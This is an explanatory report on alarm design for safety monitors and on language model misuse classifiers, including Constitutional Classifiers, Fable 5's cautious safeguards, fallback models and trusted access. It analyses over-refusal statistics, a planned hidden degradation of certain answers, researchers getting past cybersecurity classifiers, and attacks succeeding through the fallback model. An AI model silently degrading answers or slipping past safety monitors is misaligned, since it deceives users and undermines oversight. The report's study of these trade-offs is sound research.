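A **graded warning** shows people which alarms need the fastest response. Suppose a remote operator checks the alarms from the traffic-sign monitor described at the start of this report. With a threshold of 0.4, the monitor raises 54 alarms, of which 4 are justified. The designers could show alarms with scores of 0.8 or more in red and the rest in amber. Of the 12 red alarms, 2 are justified (17%), compared with 2 of the 42 amber ones (5%). The operator can deal with the red alarms first and still see the amber ones. But half of the detected errors are amber, so the benefit disappears if operators learn to ignore that colour.

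Designers can also **show the likelihood** that an alarm is right, but a conservative bound is a poor choice for this display. In the earlier example of an uncertainty wrapper, the classifier made no errors on 100 rainy images and the bound on its error rate was 3%. If its true error rate in rain is 0.5%, an operator who sees "3%" will find only a sixth of the errors they expect, and may start to discount every figure on the display. The monitor can use the bound to decide when to raise an alarm but show the operator the best estimate.

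**Grouping alarms** prevents one problem from interrupting people repeatedly. Wong and colleagues calculated that silencing a patient's alerts for eight hours after the first would greatly reduce their number, though most of the remaining alerts would still be false. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same rule, the area under the ROC curve fell from 0.62 to 0.53, hardly better than chance. An early false alert could silence the monitor just before sepsis began. Designers could reduce this risk by letting the alarm sound again if the score rises well above its earlier level.

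Process plants often set **limits on alarms per operator**. Industry guidance treats an average of one alarm every 10 minutes as acceptable and more than 10 in 10 minutes as a flood that nobody can handle properly. If one person supervises 20 vehicles, the acceptable rate allows each vehicle an average of one alarm every 200 minutes. Even when the average is within this limit, many vehicles can need help at once, as in the San Francisco power cut.

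Another remedy is to have a person review the monitor's output before it reaches busy staff. In 19 US hospitals, nurses working remotely reviewed hourly risk scores for patients who might deteriorate. Taj and colleagues report that the risk of death within 30 days of an alert was 16% lower than at hospitals that had not yet adopted the system. The hospitals were not randomised, so other differences between them may explain part of the reduction.

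### How behaviour changes the threshold calculation

When a fallback is automatic, lowering the threshold cannot increase the number of missed hazards. It can do so when people have to respond. In this invented example, a monitor checks 10,000 situations, 100 of them hazardous, and staff respond to fewer of the justified alarms as precision falls:

| Threshold | Hazards with an alarm | False alarms | Alarm precision | Response to justified alarms | Hazards handled | Hazards unhandled |
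|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70 | 70 | 50% | 90% | 63 | 37 |
| Medium | 85 | 255 | 25% | 80% | 68 | 32 |
| Low | 95 | 855 | 10% | 60% | 57 | 43 |

The monitor detects 10 more hazards at the low threshold than at the medium one, but 11 more go unhandled. Lowering the threshold would help only if staff still responded to more than about 72% of justified alarms, which is 85/95 of the share they responded to before.

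People may also notice some hazards without an alarm. If *d* is the share of hazards that raise an alarm, *r* the share of those alarms that people act on, and *u* the share of the remaining hazards that they notice themselves, then

share of hazards handled = *d* × *r* + (1 − *d*) × *u*

When *u* is 40%, the high threshold becomes the best choice, with 75 hazards handled, compared with 74 for the medium threshold and 59 for the low one. But *u* may fall if people come to assume that no alarm means no hazard.

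Designers have to measure *r* and *u* with the people who will use the monitor, because a calibration set contains neither. They also have to measure them again after some months, when staff have learned how often the monitor is wrong. The response rates in the example are invented, and a real decline could be much less steep. The students in the gauge experiment accepted 93% of justified alarms at a precision of 56%, and the Johns Hopkins clinicians dismissed 29% of the justified alerts in the group described above.

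Inflating an error estimate has the same effect as lowering the alarm threshold. This can make a system less safe when a person has to respond to the alarms, even if it would make a system with an automatic fallback safer. In the last row of the table, 43% of hazards go unhandled, although the monitor would still satisfy a guarantee that it misses at most 5% of them.

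## How much false refusal do language model providers accept?

Language model providers also run safety monitors. Even a correct answer can do harm if it helps someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, so providers use misuse classifiers, which are smaller models that check users' requests and the main model's answers for dangerous content. After an alarm, the provider can refuse the request, cut the answer off partway, ask for proof of identity or pass the request to a weaker model. Any of these responses to a harmless request is a false refusal, although a weaker model still gives some answer.

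### Why misuse is harder to detect than a misread sign

A person who wants a dangerous answer can keep rewording the request to get past a monitor, whereas traffic signs don't change in response to one. This deliberate distribution shift makes the miss rate on known attacks a poor guide to the miss rate on new ones.

Real misuse is also rare and hard to label. Deciding whether a page of chemistry would help someone make a weapon takes expert judgement, unlike checking whether a sign reads 50. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used a language model to make this judgement. It checked whether an answer covered enough of the topics on a prepared list and offered concrete steps.

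The same request can also be legitimate from one person and dangerous from another. In July 2026 Anthropic published the four categories that its cybersecurity classifiers are meant to distinguish:

| Category | Example | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, which means attacking a client's network with permission to find its weaknesses | Block |
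| Low-risk dual use | Finding weaknesses that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing security updates | Allow |

A penetration tester and a criminal may type the same words. Anthropic acknowledges that the difference lies in who is doing the work and with what authorisation. A score calculated from the text alone doesn't include that information, so no threshold can tell them apart. The classifier is working as intended when it blocks either one, so the provider has no reason to count blocking the tester as a false alarm. Published false alarm figures can therefore leave out many legitimate users whom the safeguards block.

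### From 0.38% to 0.05% of requests

Anthropic's classifiers get their name from a "constitution", a list of rules about which content is allowed and which is not. The developers use it to generate artificial examples for training. The first system had one classifier for requests and another for answers, and it guarded against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It refused 0.38% of production traffic, meaning all requests from real users, and added 23% to the computing cost. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, write that these costs made the system less practical to deploy. Their replacement has two stages:

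1. A linear probe, a simple formula applied to the main model's internal values, scores every exchange while the model is writing its answer. The model has already calculated these values, so the probe costs almost nothing.
2. If the score passes a threshold, a separate classifier reads the request and the answer together. A weighted average of the two scores then determines whether the system refuses.

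In a trial on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed about 5.5% of requests to the second stage. The system flagged 0.05% of all requests for refusal, or about one in 110 of those reaching the second stage. An alarm from the first stage only triggers a closer look, so the designers can make that stage very sensitive. In an earlier two-stage version, they set the first threshold to catch the vast majority of known attacks, and the second to flag 0.1% of the conversations in a public collection. They also trained the probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens, so that a single odd word would be less likely to block a harmless answer.

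Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems, including their own version of the older design:

| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Share of all requests refused | Serious weaknesses found per million attack attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100 | 0.073% | 19 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 9 |
| Two stages, without the probe | 28 | 0.036% | 9 |
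| Two stages, with the probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5 |

The often-quoted fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% makes the new design look better than this comparison does, because here the older design refused only 0.073% and two of the alternatives refused less than the final system. The clearest gain is that the new design uses less compute. The evidence for better protection is weaker, because it rests on a single serious weakness found in about 198,000 attempts on the final system. Even if the attempts were independent, the 95% upper bound on the rate of serious weaknesses would be about 24 per million, which is above the rate observed for the older design.

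The 0.05% is a share of all requests, and most people never ask about pathogens or nerve agents. If 1% of requests concern such subjects and all the refusals fall among them, the refusal rate for those requests is 5%, a hundred times the published figure. The 0.05% also includes justified refusals as well as false ones, so it isn't strictly a false alarm rate.

### Claude Fable 5 and the safety margin

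Anthropic accepted far more false alarms for Claude Fable 5, which it released on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted organisations could use, but stronger safeguards. Its classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one. When a classifier raised an alarm, the older, weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic wrote in the launch announcement that it had tuned the safeguards cautiously and that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions. Opus 4.8 handled most requests in biology and chemistry.

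The 5% is a share of sessions, while the 0.05% above is a share of requests, so the two are not comparable. If each session contained 20 requests and each request independently had a 0.25% chance of an alarm, about 5% of sessions would have at least one alarm.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains this caution as a safety margin. The company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier release. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that misuse could be catastrophic, and that the company launched the model with almost all biology requests blocked because waiting for better classifiers would have delayed it by weeks or months for everyone, including the many users who never ask about biology.

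Within a day of the launch, the classifiers were sending routine questions about mitochondria, mRNA vaccines and cancer to the weaker model, according to Silicon Canals. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes reports of harmless requests that stopped a session mid-task. The founder of a company that routes requests between models told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). These reports are anecdotal, but Anthropic acknowledged that many users had complained that the safeguards were too broad.

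Anthropic had planned a safeguard that would make Fable 5 less effective for some requests about developing advanced language models, without telling the user. Willison (2026) reports that the company apologised after an outcry and made these interventions visible. A hidden false alarm is especially harmful because the user may rely on a poor answer, and nobody knows to report the mistake.

The number of false alarms then rose. Researchers at Amazon found a way past some of the cybersecurity safeguards, and on 12 June the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5. Anthropic had no quick way to check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone until 1 July. Anthropic's own tests showed that several weaker models could produce the results in Amazon's report, but it still trained a new classifier. The classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but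 also flagged more harmless coding and debugging. Anthropic had a strong incentive to be cautious, because a single publicised miss had just led it to suspend the model for nearly three weeks.

### What later versions changed

Anthropic has since narrowed the safeguards. It published these figures in 2026:

| Date | Change | Figure | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Launch of Fable 5 | Less than 5% | Sessions in which a safeguard triggered |
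| August | Rewritten rules for the biology classifier | About 85% fewer | Biology-related fallbacks |
| September | New cybersecurity classifier with Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer | Cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool |

Only the first figure is a rate. The other two are reductions from starting points that the announcements don't give, so they can't show how many false alarms remain. In August, the 85% figure referred to all biology-related fallbacks, but Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* applies it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine.

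False alarms can fall because the classifier improves or because the policy becomes more permissive. The September figure reflects both, because Anthropic also began letting Fable 5.1 search for software vulnerabilities, though not write programs that exploit them. For biology, the company reports that the retrained classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but the August announcement doesn't include a miss rate. Outside readers therefore can't tell how much of the improvement came from a better ROC curve and how much from a different point on the same curve.

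Fable 5.2, released in November, keeps strong safeguards in both fields, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### Does a weaker model make false alarms cheap?

Anthropic argued at the launch that an answer from Opus 4.8 was far better for the user than a refusal. Mercor, a company that tests AI models on professional work, offers a rough check in *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*. It ran its tests before the suspension and again in July with the new classifier. The share of software engineering tasks that Fable 5 completed fell from about 65% to 55%. Nearly all of the loss came from diagnosing faults in running systems, where success fell from 70% to 50%. On office tasks from professional services, the result barely changed (43.6% and 43.3%).

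Opus 4.8 completed 45% of the software tasks. If the flagged tasks were typical, a fallback reduced the chance of success by about 20 percentage points, while a refusal would have reduced it by the full 65. By this measure, a false alarm that leads to a fallback does less than a third as much harm as one that leads to a refusal. That advantage disappears if the provider responds by tolerating more than about three times as many false alarms.

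The classifiers also lower performance on tasks outside cybersecurity. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of long technical tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1, the same model with stronger safeguards, scored 55.8%. The commentator paddo (2026) points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that the tasks cover subjects such as physics simulation and formal proofs, not cybersecurity. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which its earlier, less precise cybersecurity safeguards intervened, so the gap may be smaller with the newer ones.

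Some false alarms don't lead to a fallback at all. In a test of computer use, Fable 5.1 scored zero on every task in which a safeguard intervened. Developers who build their own products on Fable 5 or 5.1 have to set up the fallback themselves, and until they do, a blocked request simply stops. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* lists further costs for users:

- The conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back, and the original request may then trigger the classifier again. One false alarm can affect everything that follows, as it did for the simulated car that never set off again after a stop.
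- The classifiers also check files, search results and stored memories, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block.
- Anthropic charges for some blocked requests even if the user receives no output from Fable. It does so in biology, distillation and language model development, where it reports its lowest false alarm rates, to make coordinated attacks more expensive.

The harm from a false refusal depends mostly on what the user needed. In August Anthropic made the newer Opus 5 the fallback for Fable 5 in biology. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 scored 61 points on a general index of useful work, and Fable 5 with its fallback scored 60. Someone who asks about a blood test may lose almost nothing when the fallback answers. But the weaker model is a safe fallback because it lacks the most dangerous skills, and a vaccine researcher or penetration tester may need those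 skills for legitimate work. In August Anthropic described Fable 5 as not yet usable for professional biology research and drug development.

A weaker model can also be easier to manipulate. In Anthropic's tests with the safeguards switched on, paddo reports, successful attacks tended to come through the fallback model, which also answered some requests that the stronger model would have refused. The classifier had sent the most suspicious requests to the model with weaker defences. The fallback limits how much expert help an attacker can get, but it doesn't make every answer safer.

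### Trusted access

Providers can reduce false refusals for professionals by verifying who is asking, which the text of a request cannot establish. Anthropic has two verification programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. Approved users get a model with looser safeguards in their own field, while the other safeguards stay in place. The provider can then allow requests from these users that it still refuses from everyone else.

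OpenAI uses similar methods. In early 2026 it began rerouting some requests with a high cybersecurity risk from its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex to the older GPT-5.2, and it let security professionals regain access by verifying their identity. For biology, as Cunningham and colleagues describe, OpenAI first uses a fast classifier to detect whether a conversation concerns the subject, and if so runs a check for danger that takes more computation. A false alarm at the first stage therefore uses only a little extra computation. By contrast, Fable 5 at its launch in effect triggered a fallback for most biology requests because of their subject alone, so false alarms affected users directly.

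Verification helps only the users who can get verified. In September 2026 Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, and its life sciences programme had just enrolled its first participants. A student, an independent researcher or a small foreign company could have an equally good reason to ask and still get the weaker model. Verification also creates a new way to miss a hazard, since an approved user may misuse their access or lose control of their account.

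Anthropic also offers a product that limits what the model can be used for rather than who can use it. Claude Security uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a customer's code for vulnerabilities and suggest repairs, which a person then reviews. The customer benefits from the stronger model's skills but cannot give it arbitrary instructions.
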